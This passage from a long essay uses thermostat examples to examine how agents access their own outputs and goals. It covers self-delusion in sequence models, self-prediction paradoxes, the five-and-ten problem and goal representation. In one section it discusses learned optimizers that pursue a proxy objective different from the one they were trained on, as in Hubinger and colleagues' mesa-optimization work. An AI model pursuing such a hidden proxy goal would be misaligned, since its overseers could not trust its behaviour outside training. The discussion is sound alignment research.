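Now suppose the controller has kept no copy and gives "on" and "off" equal odds. If the window is open, the probability that the room stays cold is the average of 0.7 and 0.9, or 0.8. If it is closed, the probability is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5. Then

P(open | not warm) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.615

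The second controller learns less because a cold room now has another possible explanation: the heater was never on. By the same calculation, it assigns a probability of about 0.69 to having left the heater off, even though the heater was on. Because it has access to its output only through the output's effects, it has to use one thermometer reading to infer both what it did and the state of the window.

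The command alone carries no information about the window, because the controller chose it without observing the window. The command becomes useful when the controller combines it with the thermometer reading, as with the two cells of the scrambled bit.

If one "on" command in five never reaches the heater, even a perfect copy of the command is less useful for inferring whether the window is open. The room then stays cold with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74 if the window is open, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 if it is closed. Given a cold room, the probability that the window is open falls from 0.875 to 0.74. A controller that treated its record of commands as a record of what the heater did would be too confident that the window was open.

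### When a record misleads

A controller can have a perfect copy of its command, use it in its calculations and still go wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. A language model, for example, predicts the next piece of text. The problem can arise when a sequence model learns from records of an expert at work and is then used as a controller, carrying out whatever it predicts the expert would do.

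Imagine a caretaker who can see the window. He heats the room with probability 0.9 when the window is closed and 0.1 when it is open. A model learns from his log and then takes over, but it has no view of the window. Before its first move it gives heating a probability of 0.5, so it chooses at random and happens to heat. If the caretaker had done this, his choice would have been good evidence about the window:

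P(closed | heat) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The model's own choice is not evidence, because it was effectively a coin toss. But a model that simply adds its action to the sequence and predicts what comes next will make the same calculation. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If the model heats a second time without reading the thermometer, the probability it assigns to a closed window rises to about 0.99.

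The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention. Setting the heater to "on" from outside cuts the link from the window to the decision, which gives

P(closed | do(heat)) = 0.5

In general, if θ is the hidden fact, the two ways of updating after an action a and an observation o are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action given the hidden fact. In this setting, treating an output as self-caused means leaving that factor out.

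How a model treats its own actions also affects its later decisions. If the room again fails to warm, a model that treats its heating as an intervention assigns probability 0.875 to the window being open, as does the controller with a copy of its command. A model that treats its heating as evidence assigns about 0.44. If the window stays as it is and the models imitate the caretaker again, the first heats with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.55.

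Ortega and colleagues ran a similar test with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert, who knew which was best, chose it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The imitator, which did not know, played three runs of twenty rounds with each of two methods. When it treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, choosing it 19 times out of 20 in one of them. When it treated them as interventions, it had moved to the best machine by the end of all three runs. Six runs would be weak evidence on their own, but here they only illustrate a result that follows from the formulas.

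Control engineers seldom face this problem, because their models do not assign probabilities to the controller's own actions. The POMDP update has no factor for how likely the agent was to choose a, so it already treats a as coming from outside the model. The delusion arises when one model both predicts an informed expert and generates actions. It disappears if the model observes the window directly, and it matters little when other observations make the hidden fact fairly clear.

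Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". They qualify this by pointing out that the right calculation depends on what causes what. If people in the building open the window whenever the radiator gets hot, switching the heater on does make an open window more likely.

Their rule also assumes that the system still has every observation it acted on. Suppose a controller loses its temperature readings in a power cut but finds "heater on at six" in its log. It would have switched the heater on only if the room was cold, so the entry is evidence about the temperature at six. The controller can properly use this evidence as long as it reasons from how it makes choices, not how the caretaker does. To do that, it must still know that the entry is its own.

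Ortega and colleagues compare their intervention to the efference copy, which keeps an animal from mistaking its own actions for events in the environment. They propose training a model to make this distinction through "counterfactual teaching". The model chooses an action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals the action he would have taken. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, while the model's own action goes into the history. A record of the expert's past actions cannot replace him, because it does not show what he would have done after a choice that only the model made.

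### Language models and the effects of their outputs

A basic language model produces text one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text it uses to compute the next. It therefore has access to its recent output, but nothing in this process distinguishes what it wrote from what someone else wrote. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, saying the menu has tacos. Each time, the assistant agrees, then goes back to cheeseburgers at the next question.

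Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this arrangement to delusions of control, since the model's output becomes part of its own sensory input. Their main claim concerns the model's effects on the world and starts from active inference, a theory that organisms reduce the mismatch between prediction and sensation both by revising their predictions and by changing the world. In their view, language models already act on the world, because people carry out plans that models write and other software uses their text. But the models of 2023 mostly lacked a tight loop from those actions back to perception, because developers trained a new model only once a year or so and the training included little of what earlier models had brought about.

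Kulveit and colleagues illustrate why the loop matters by imagining a person whose only sensory input is a stream of pictures from dozens of security cameras. Knowing her hair colour would help her find herself on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better. She would know that she had just waved and could look for a picture that matched, whereas the pictures alone would show her only that someone was waving.

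Tool use has closed much of this gap within a single task. A model can output a line of code or a request for a web page. Another program carries it out and adds the result, which may be an error message, to the text that the model reads next. If a model edits a program and a test then fails, the record of the edit helps it interpret the failure, just as the record of the "on" command helped the controller interpret a cold room. Kulveit and colleagues had foreseen some of this, since they counted web search as a "minimal version" of the loop. But a model can now go through many rounds of acting and checking in one task.

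They mainly had in mind the loop from a model's actions after release to the training of later models, and tool use does not close that loop. A model that reads an error message has access to the effect of its action while the message stays in its working text, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Developers do train models on tasks with tools, so the effects of actions taken in training can shape the weights. Effects in the outside world reach later models more slowly, through conversations that a developer keeps for training or pages that end up in a new data set.

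Chat systems also now mark which parts of a conversation came from the user, the model or a tool. This supplies the label that the landlord's log lacked, although a model still has to learn to use it. Whether models can recognise their own text without a label is a question for experiments. Text can also lose its label when it passes through a tool. If a model writes a guess into a notes file and opens the file the next day, the guess arrives as file contents, marked the same way as a document that someone else wrote. A model that takes it as independent support for the same guess makes the mistake of the imitator that heated the room and inferred that the window was closed.

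## Limits on a system's access to its own future outputs

A system can record a command as soon as it has sent it. Predicting a command correctly is harder, because the prediction may lead the system to send a different one. In the extreme case, a device reads a prediction of its next bit and outputs the opposite, so every prediction it reads is false.

### The diagonal argument

Philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s argued about devices that read a prediction of their output and then do the opposite. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reduce the case to three equations. Let P be the prediction and A the device's output. The predictor must make P = A, but the device reads P and makes A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. Logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument, after a proof in which Georg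 Cantor changed every digit along the diagonal of a table.

Even a predictor that knows every detail of the device cannot give it a correct prediction. If the predictor follows a rule to predict 0 whenever it finds no prediction that would come true, then everyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can work out that the device will output 1. But the predictor still can't give the device a prediction of 1, because the device would read it and output 0. Some philosophers thought that a faster predictor could succeed by revising its answer at the last moment, but waiting until the device can no longer respond hardly counts as predicting. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by requiring the prediction at a fixed time that leaves the device long enough to react.

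A device that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do could be a single electronic component that inverts its input. An outsider who keeps the prediction from the device can be right every time. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, a 2024 paper, denies that the paradox has any implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. Rummens and Cuypers disagree, because they ask whether something inside the universe could predict everything that happens there, including what follows when it reveals its predictions. To show a limit on self-access, it is enough that nobody can always give the device a correct prediction.

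A system may be unable to predict its own output correctly if the prediction can affect that output. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) imagines Bob, who does the opposite of whatever a prediction machine tells him, and then supposes that Bob is also the machine. Bob can't hide his prediction from himself, as a separate machine could, so if the prediction affects his choice, he will do the opposite of what he predicted.

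Most ways of responding to a prediction allow at least one correct prediction. A one-bit device can respond in four ways: always output 0, always output 1, copy the prediction or invert it. If its output is fixed, one of the two possible predictions is correct, and if it inverts the prediction, neither is. If it copies the prediction, both are correct, but whoever supplies the prediction also decides what the device does.

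### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with no wish to defy predictions can still go wrong by reasoning about its own output. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its small universe, which pays out the value of the bill the agent takes. Let A be the agent's choice and U the payout. The agent follows three steps.

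1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five.
3. Otherwise it takes the ten.

If the search is long enough, an agent following this procedure always takes the five, even though taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 10.

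The problem comes from how standard logic treats "if". The statement "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. If the agent takes the five, then "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10" are both vacuously true, because A = 10 is false.

Let S be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent can reason as follows.

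- Suppose that S has a proof. The search will find it and, because 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
- The universe will then pay 5, which makes the first half of S true. The agent will not have taken the ten, so the second half is vacuously true.
- So if S has a proof, S is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, does the rest. It states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", the system can also prove S. In symbols, with □ for "is provable",

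□(□S → S) → □S.

The agent has just proved the statement in the brackets, so S has a proof. The agent finds that proof and takes the five. Every step is valid, and S is true, but the agent mistakenly treats a vacuous statement about the ten as information about what would happen if it took the ten.

Spurious proofs can also mislead an agent that doesn't follow the arbitrary rule of taking the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever bill the first proof supports taking. In this universe it takes the ten, because the honest proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent may find the spurious proof first.

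Reasoning with probabilities has a similar problem. An agent that is certain it will take the five assigns zero probability to taking the ten, so the probability of any payout given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined.

An outsider does not have this difficulty. She can replace the agent with one that takes the ten and see what payoff results, which amounts to the intervention do(A = 10). The agent cannot simply use her method, because it must first decide which other parts of the world to change along with its choice. For example, the same program might also be running in a copy of the agent or in the head of someone predicting it. Demski and Garrabrant take the problem to show that we lack a good account of how an agent that can reason about itself compares its options, although people take the ten without trouble. They are not predicting that real machines will fail to take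 it.

### What the repairs cost

One repair has the agent look, before comparing payouts, for a proof that it will not take some action, and take that action if it finds one. This breaks the argument above because if S had a proof, the agent could then prove that it would take the five and not the ten, and it would take the ten. As long as its reasoning is sound and its search is thorough enough, the agent never finds a proof that it will not take some action.

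However, this rule makes the agent a contrary device towards its own proofs, so it can't prove what it is about to do. A mistake in its reasoning could also be dangerous. For example, T4, the thermostat that can inspect and change its target, would run the heater all night if it followed this rule and wrongly "proved" that it never would.

An agent that is uncertain about its own choice can still misjudge the option it rarely takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It gives going right some probability, but it expects an agent with damaged circuits to do all sorts of harmful things, so going right looks terrible and it keeps going left.

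Forced exploration gives the agent better evidence by making it try every action occasionally. Taking the five once in a hundred choices costs it five cents per choice on average. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it may treat what it learns as a special case. One way to arrange this is to make it switch actions whenever it is too sure what it will do. With a limit of 99 per cent, an agent with accurate probabilities has to take each bill at least 1 per cent of the time. The rule therefore keeps the agent's access to its next output partial.

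Exploration can also mislead a system in a less obvious way, because an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read his program. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that is a random experiment, or may not think it worth punishing. An applicant who learned from such experiments would conclude that stealing is profitable. But if stealing became his normal policy, the interviewer would see it in the program and not hire him.

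Reflective oracles deal with the contradiction in self-prediction. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no program can settle. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it answers at random where a fixed answer would be false. Suppose the contrary device asks, "Will I output 1 with a probability above one half?" and outputs 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. Either fixed answer would be false, because the device would never output 1 if the oracle always said yes and would always output 1 if it always said no. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the probability of a 1 is exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to give either answer at that threshold. The device can then have a correct probability for its output, but not a correct prediction of the output itself.

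Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on these oracles need unlimited computing power and must know all the consequences of their beliefs. The oracles also don't provide a way to evaluate an action that the agent is certain it won't take.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops the assumption of unlimited knowledge. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, so an agent can be uncertain about its own output even though its program determines that output. Probabilities are usually called coherent if no series of bets could guarantee a loss. Full coherence requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, so logical induction requires protection only against bets that someone could work out fairly quickly. Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents without complete logical knowledge can also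 run into the five-and-ten problem, for instance if an agent becomes nearly certain that it will take the five and never finds out what taking the ten would have yielded.

### Deliberation and self-prediction

Philosophers have also debated whether people can assign probabilities to their options while choosing between them, for example whether someone still deciding whether to go for a walk can think it 70 per cent likely that they will. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing does not give any option a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, is that the chooser gives the options no probabilities at all. Levi applies the strong thesis only to the present choice, and allows that people can predict their own later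 choices as they predict anyone else's.

Both philosophers start from the idea that bets reveal probabilities. If the most you would pay for a bet that returns 200 is 90, your probability of winning is 0.45. As Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument, this method fails for your own actions. Suppose you would rather stay at home than take a walk unless walking gained you more than 4. A bet on your walking that costs 10 and returns 15 gains you 5, so you accept it and walk. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 gains you only 2, so you decline. The price is two thirds of the return in both cases, so your decision depends on the gain and not on any probability that you will walk.

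Rabinowicz objects that you should accept the first bet only if you are sure you will then walk. This means being certain that you will act rationally, which conflicts with even the weak thesis.

Levi argues differently. Suppose you prefer action a to action b, and someone offers you a bet that pays out if you do a. Since you can accept the bet and then do a, you have no reason to refuse it at any price up to the full payout. If your betting rates measure your probabilities, you must be certain that you will do a. So by the weak thesis, b was never an option. The same reasoning would eliminate every inferior option, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this by denying that you have probabilities for what you will do.

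Rabinowicz replies that being willing to take the bet and do action a together does not show that you would take the bet on its own. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Levi answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the action together. In Levi's view, someone who has to wonder whether they will do a after taking the bet is no longer choosing between a and b.

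These arguments show that bets are a poor way to measure how likely you think you are to choose each of your present options, because offering the bet changes the choice. You may still have such probabilities. Levi grants that someone could have them without incoherence, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation.

Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, entirely rejects the thesis that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating, and suggests several uses for such probabilities. One of his objections is that a gap in a person's probabilities would create others. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign probabilities to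 the man's choice when the man himself can't, since he usually has better evidence about it than they do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common. A detective who was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it is between opinions while he considers new evidence. Liu and Price also think that deliberation changes what a question about oneself means. If someone at breakfast asks whether you will have toast, you normally answer by deciding, not by reviewing how often you have had it before. Your phone could still calculate a probability from your past breakfasts. They say the phone is not part of the agent in their sense, because it does not share responsibility for the decision, but they accept that someone could use "agent" more broadly. Under an access-based definition, whether the system has access to that probability depends on whether it includes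 the phone.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, read the disagreement between James Joyce and Levi as mostly about which states to call beliefs. Joyce treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. But they point out that he also thinks a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, and they quote him as saying that the reasoning "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A" is always a fallacy.

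A thermostat can have usable access to a forecast of its own choice without using the forecast to make that choice. Suppose T4's log shows that it chose to heat on 70 of the last 100 evenings like this one. T4 could use the 70 per cent figure to warn a fuel supplier while it is still comparing the options for tonight. It would make a mistake only if it counted the figure as a reason to heat.

### Which options does an agent know it has?

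An agent may be wrong about what it can do. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Wolfgang Schwarz derives a puzzle from this. When we judge what someone ought to do given limited information, we seem to make three assumptions. First, what she ought to do depends only on what is accessible to her. Second, if she ought to do something, she can do it. Third, what is accessible to her settles that she can do something only if her evidence entails that she can. Together, these imply that whenever someone ought to do something, her evidence guarantees that she can. Yet people often lack such a guarantee.

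Schwarz adapts a case from Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor with three drugs for a patient's minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which, so she ought to give drug A. Suppose someone has secretly replaced the drug in A's packaging with drug C. Jill can no longer give drug A, though everything accessible to her is the same. Schwarz would now say that she ought to give the drug in A's packaging. But the packaging might be empty, or a seizure might stop her from opening it. Each such possibility requires a more cautious description of her option, until it describes only something like trying or deciding, which Schwarz calls a "willing".

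Schwarz explains how agents could always know which willings are available to them by imagining how one might design a robot. The robot chooses from a fixed list of motor commands (X1, X2, etc.), each connected to its motors by a wire. Its database records what each command tends to do. For example, X2 usually raises the left arm, but makes the arm press against a wall if one is in the way. The robot can be unsure about any of these effects, but there is no point in it doubting whether it can choose X2 at all. If it suspected that something would block the choice, it might try to choose X2, but the same doubt would then arise about trying. Once it has issued a command, it knows which one it issued without feedback from its sensors.

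The database contains nothing about what causes the robot to choose a command. This omission keeps the robot from reasoning like someone who thinks, "I would hire a limousine only if I were rich, so if I hire one I'll be rich." It would also protect the robot from the five-and-ten problem, since the robot would have no premises for proving which command it will choose. But as Schwarz acknowledges, the omission makes the robot's picture of the world inaccurate, because its choices are physical events with causes. The inaccuracy matters when someone else can read the robot's program. A robot applying for the security guard's job could not take into account that the interviewer's decision and its own later thefts both depend on that program.

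A definition of agency can reasonably require that, before a choice, a system has access to the commands it could issue and their probable effects. A fallible estimate of which command it will issue may also be useful. But requiring a guaranteed correct forecast would be too demanding, because it would favour simpler devices. T1, the metal strip that switches at 20 degrees whatever anyone predicts, could be given a correct forecast every time, though it has no use for one. T4 could not always be given a correct forecast if it were able to respond by doing something else. After the choice, a definition can require a record, because once T4 has sent "on" and logged it, nothing T4 does on reading the log can make the entry false.

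## Access to one's own goals

Access to goals is separate from access to outputs. A thermostat, for example, could log every command it sends and still hold no record of the temperature those commands are meant to produce. Access to goals also comes in degrees, which the following list, reconstructed from several literatures, orders from weakest to strongest.

- **Implicit goal.** The system's construction makes it bring about an outcome, but no separate part of it settles which outcome.
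- **Stored goal.** The system has a goal variable, and its behaviour follows the value held there.
- **Recognised goal.** The system also uses the value as information about its own aims, for instance to predict what it will do.
- **Revisable goal.** The system can compare the goal with alternatives and replace it.

T1, the metal strip, has an implicit goal, while T2 and T3 have stored ones. T3's log gives it more access to its outputs than T2 has, but T3 still uses its target only for comparison with a temperature. T4 is harder to classify because it could read and overwrite its register in a very simple way. For example, a fixed rule such as "when the tank is nearly empty, write 17" would change the goal without T4 ever using the old one. If T4 reads the 20 and works out how much fuel it will burn to keep the room at that temperature, it has a recognised goal. If it then does the same calculation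 for 17 and chooses between the two, its goal is revisable.

### Goals that someone else supplies

Some definitions of agency require even less than an implicit goal. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) sort everything into a hierarchy, written in Z, a notation for specifying software. An object is anything with a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform. A goal is a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment, and an agent is an object together with at least one goal. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals.

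An agent's goal can belong to someone else. If I fill a cup with coffee, the cup is my agent for storing coffee. If I turn it upside down on a pile of papers, it is my agent for holding them down, and if it sits unused on a table, it is only an object. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one itself. People can disagree about whether an object is serving a goal. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea will leave it alone if he thinks a customer is still drinking it, and clear it if he doesn't.

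This suits their purpose of tracking who is using what in a world with many agents. But a goal of this kind can change without any change in the system. If the owner of an unused cup sitting on a pile of papers decides to use it as a paperweight, the cup becomes an agent without changing physically. A stored goal can't change this way, because a different goal requires a different value inside the system.

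### Goals that a program consults

A program can pursue a goal without containing any description of it. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues criticize the agent programming languages of their time for using "goal" to mean a sequence of actions, which they call a goal-to-do. For example, "run the heater for twenty minutes" is a goal-to-do, while "the room is warm" is a goal-to-be, or declarative goal. A program that contains a declarative goal can detect when it has succeeded early or look for another way to succeed.

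In the language GOAL, each agent has a mental state ⟨Σ, Γ⟩. The belief base Σ and the goal base Γ are sets of sentences that satisfy four conditions.

1. The beliefs in Σ do not contradict one another.
2. No goal in Γ follows from the beliefs in Σ.
3. No goal in Γ contradicts itself.
4. Whatever follows logically from a goal in Γ is also in Γ, unless the agent already believes it.

The agent chooses actions by testing what is in its belief and goal databases. Bφ means that φ is believed, and Gφ means that φ is a goal. A heating program could close the window when G(warm) and B(window open) both hold, and call an engineer when G(warm) and B(heater broken) both hold. Any number of rules can test the same entry.

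Separate goals may conflict. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies, and GOAL does not combine them into the impossible goal of being at both. Under the second condition, once the agent believes that the room is warm, "the room is warm" can no longer be among its goals. This makes sense for goals that are finished once achieved, which are the kind de Boer and colleagues have in mind. A thermostat modeled this way would lose its goal every time it succeeded, and something would have to restore the goal when the room cooled.

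The sentences in the belief base, B, can describe the room, but they can't mention B or the goal base, G. So although the agent's rules refer to its goals, the agent has no beliefs about having them. It recognises its goals only in the limited sense that it treats a sentence in G as something to bring about and the same sentence in B as already true.

A system can also combine goals that it stores separately from its routines. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat that follows one curved route when it wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and another when it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small ones. If the rat combines the goals first and then plans a route, it collects all three.

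A system can sometimes read its stored goal without being able to tell what the goal is. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, researchers usually represent a goal as a function that assigns a number to each experience. As Abel and Ho point out, a reward of 7 has meaning only in relation to the other rewards. Together the rewards express preferences, and very different numbers can express the same preferences. A system that could look up only one of its rewards would therefore have read access to part of its goal variable but know nothing about its goal.

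Some goals do not fit into such a store, as Abel and Ho note in discussing a 2021 theorem by Abel and other colleagues. For example, a heating system chooses between gas and electricity once for the day and once for the night, and its owner is happy with either as long as both choices are the same. Let g and e be the rewards for choosing gas and electricity at night. If the system used gas by day, gas must score higher at night, so g > e, but if it used electricity by day, e > g. No two numbers satisfy both, so the reward would also have to depend on the earlier choice, even though a device wired to use gas every time would satisfy the owner.

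### Must a goal be explicitly represented?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. T2 stores a target but is not an optimiser, because it goes straight from a reading to a command. A thermostat that simulated several heating schedules and picked the one that stayed closest to 20 degrees would be an optimiser.

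Hubinger and colleagues care about internal structure because training can produce an optimiser whose objective differs from the one the programmers trained it on. Suppose a program learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same moves throughout training, and differ only when the program enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective that the program's search uses from its behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, although it is only the trivial one of behaving exactly as it does.

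In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimisation "notoriously difficult to define" and described this definition as very mechanistic. The requirement that the objective be "explicitly represented" is hard to apply. Nobody can point to the place in a brain that holds someone's aim of finishing a degree, and it isn't clear that a brain represents anything explicitly in the way a computer register does. A condition that excludes people would exclude the best examples we have of pursuing a goal, but if "explicit" covers patterns spread across a great many cells, it is hard to know what it leaves out. Old wall thermostats raise the same difficulty. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact closer to a metal strip or further from it, and one could call the dial's angle an explicit representation of 20 degrees or just the position of part of a switch.

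A system may also have an explicit objective that is largely inaccessible to it. A search needs only a score for each plan it considers, so the rest of the system could be like a wine drinker who reliably picks the better of two glasses but can't say what she likes about it. Such a system could learn about its objective by scoring imaginary plans and comparing the results, though this access would be slow and partial.

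### The retargeting test

One can change the part of a system thought to represent its goal and see what happens, instead of asking whether the representation is explicit. This idea comes from Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which defines an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. Such a system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target. For example, changing a few memory registers in a robot can make it take a vase to a different place, but generally no microscopic change will make a ball in a valley roll to a new spot. A tree falls in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

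To turn this into a test for a goal variable, let G be the candidate part.

1. Decide in advance which outcomes T(g) should go with each value g.
2. Set G to a new value and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the system from several starting points, disturb it along the way, and check whether it still reaches an outcome in T(g).
4. Repeat for other values.

The candidate passes if

P(outcome in T(g) | do(G = g), start at s)

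is high for every value g and starting point s in a range chosen beforehand. The disturbances show whether the system is pursuing the new end competently or has merely broken. Cutting the heater's cable also changes the temperature of the room, but then nothing makes up for an open window.

T1 and T2 behave alike until someone writes 18 into T2's register. T2's room then settles near 18, whether it starts at 15 or 23, and returns there after a window is opened and closed. If the register is set to 22, the room settles near 22. This works only for temperatures the heater can maintain. T1 has no register to change, so its room stays near 20.

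The test can also show that an apparent goal variable has no effect on a system's behavior. In the thermostat with the faulty wire, changing the 20 in the register does not change the room's temperature. Changing the signal on the wire from 17 to 19 brings the room to 19, so the signal is the stored goal that steers this device.

T1 is retargetable too, since bending its contact slightly would make it switch at 18, so the result of the test depends on which changes the tester allows. Retargeting T2 changes a value that the rest of the mechanism reads, whereas bending T1's contact changes the switch itself. The wall thermostat with a dial lies between the two, because the dial is a convenient, built-in way of bending the switch. The boundary between implicit and stored goals is therefore a matter of degree, but unlike the question of what counts as explicit, it can be studied by measuring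 how small a change is needed to retarget the system and how much else that change disturbs.

A change to what a system believes can look like a change to its goal. If T2's target is 20 degrees and its thermometer reads two degrees too high, its room settles at 18, just as it would if someone had lowered the target to 18. T2 responds only to the difference between the reading and the target, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Its behaviour would differ if it also used its readings for something else, such as a frost alarm that sounds at 3 degrees. Lowering the target doesn't affect the alarm, but with the faulty thermometer the alarm sounds only when the room is down to 1 degree. Changing a good candidate for a goal variable changes which outcome the system pursues without making its information about the world less accurate.

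Some recent machine-learning systems are designed to take the goal as a separate input. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) studies policies of the form π(a | s, φ(g)), which choose an action a from the current state s and a representation φ(g) of the goal. A good representation should keep everything needed to reach the goal and discard the rest. In these systems, the experimenter knows which input to change in order to change the goal. Language models have no such labelled input, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) attempts to study their goals through both their behaviour and their internal representations.

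Experimenters usually have to infer an animal's goals from its behavior. Abel and Ho describe a standard method, reward devaluation, in which a previously rewarding outcome stops being rewarding. For example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal and was not simply following a habit. The inference is reasonable, but moving the water changes what the rat knows about its location and leaves the rat's goal the same. The result shows that the rat can combine a goal with new information, but it doesn't show where the goal is stored.

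### Recognising a goal as one's own

T2 passes the retargeting test even though it uses its target only in a single comparison. So passing shows that a system uses a stored goal, but not that it recognises it as a goal. To show that, other processes in the system must also respond when the goal changes. Suppose someone lowers T4's target from 20 to 18 at noon. If T4's forecast for the evening drops to 18 and its fuel order shrinks before the room has had time to cool, T4 must be using the target to predict its own behaviour. If the forecast changes only after several cooler evenings, T4 is inferring its target from the room's temperature.

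T4 must also distinguish its own goal from those of other thermostats. Suppose T4 is in a flat and has a target of 20, but also stores the target of 22 from the neighbour's thermostat because heat leaks through the wall. T4 treats 20 as its own target only if it uses that number to predict its own commands and uses 22 to predict those of the neighbour's thermostat.

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, sort systems into three groups by what goals can mean to them. Goals are meaningless to the first group, although an observer may describe their behaviour as goal-directed. Systems in the second group can interpret themselves and the world as if they had goals, but this doesn't change their behaviour. Those in the third adopt the goals they find and shape their later behaviour to achieve them.

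Their algorithms let a program that starts without any notion of its goals work them out by observing its own behaviour. They imagine a robot programmed to weld panels to car doors and then fit the doors to cars. At first it only follows instructions. By observing itself, it learns to represent a goal, the state in which the panels are welded and the doors fitted. It also learns what its actions require and achieve, and that the welding must come first because it can't weld a door that is already on the car. It can then work out that picking up the torch mattered because it made the welding possible, and that a broken welding station is bad for its goal, while the colour of the car's paint doesn't matter to it.

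Botelho and colleagues say that for their purposes it doesn't matter whether goals really guide the system, as long as it sees itself as having them. A system can therefore ascribe a goal to itself without having any stored goal that steers it, and it can also ascribe the wrong one. If the thermostat with the faulty wire studied its own behaviour, it would conclude, as would anyone watching the room, that its goal was 17 degrees, although its register still held 20. A system that learns its goals this way has only an attentive observer's access to them until it adopts them. Botelho and colleagues built an agent that does adopt the goals it discovers, using a planning algorithm to pursue them. They concede that nobody has a test for whether events have meaning for a program in their sense, since a programmer can write a program to behave as if events did.

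A recent proposal places goals inside an agent's self-model, the part of its beliefs that describes the agent itself and how it interacts with the world. Some events in this model are likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen, and the proposal identifies the agent's goals with these events. Roughly, an event E is a goal if the self-model gives

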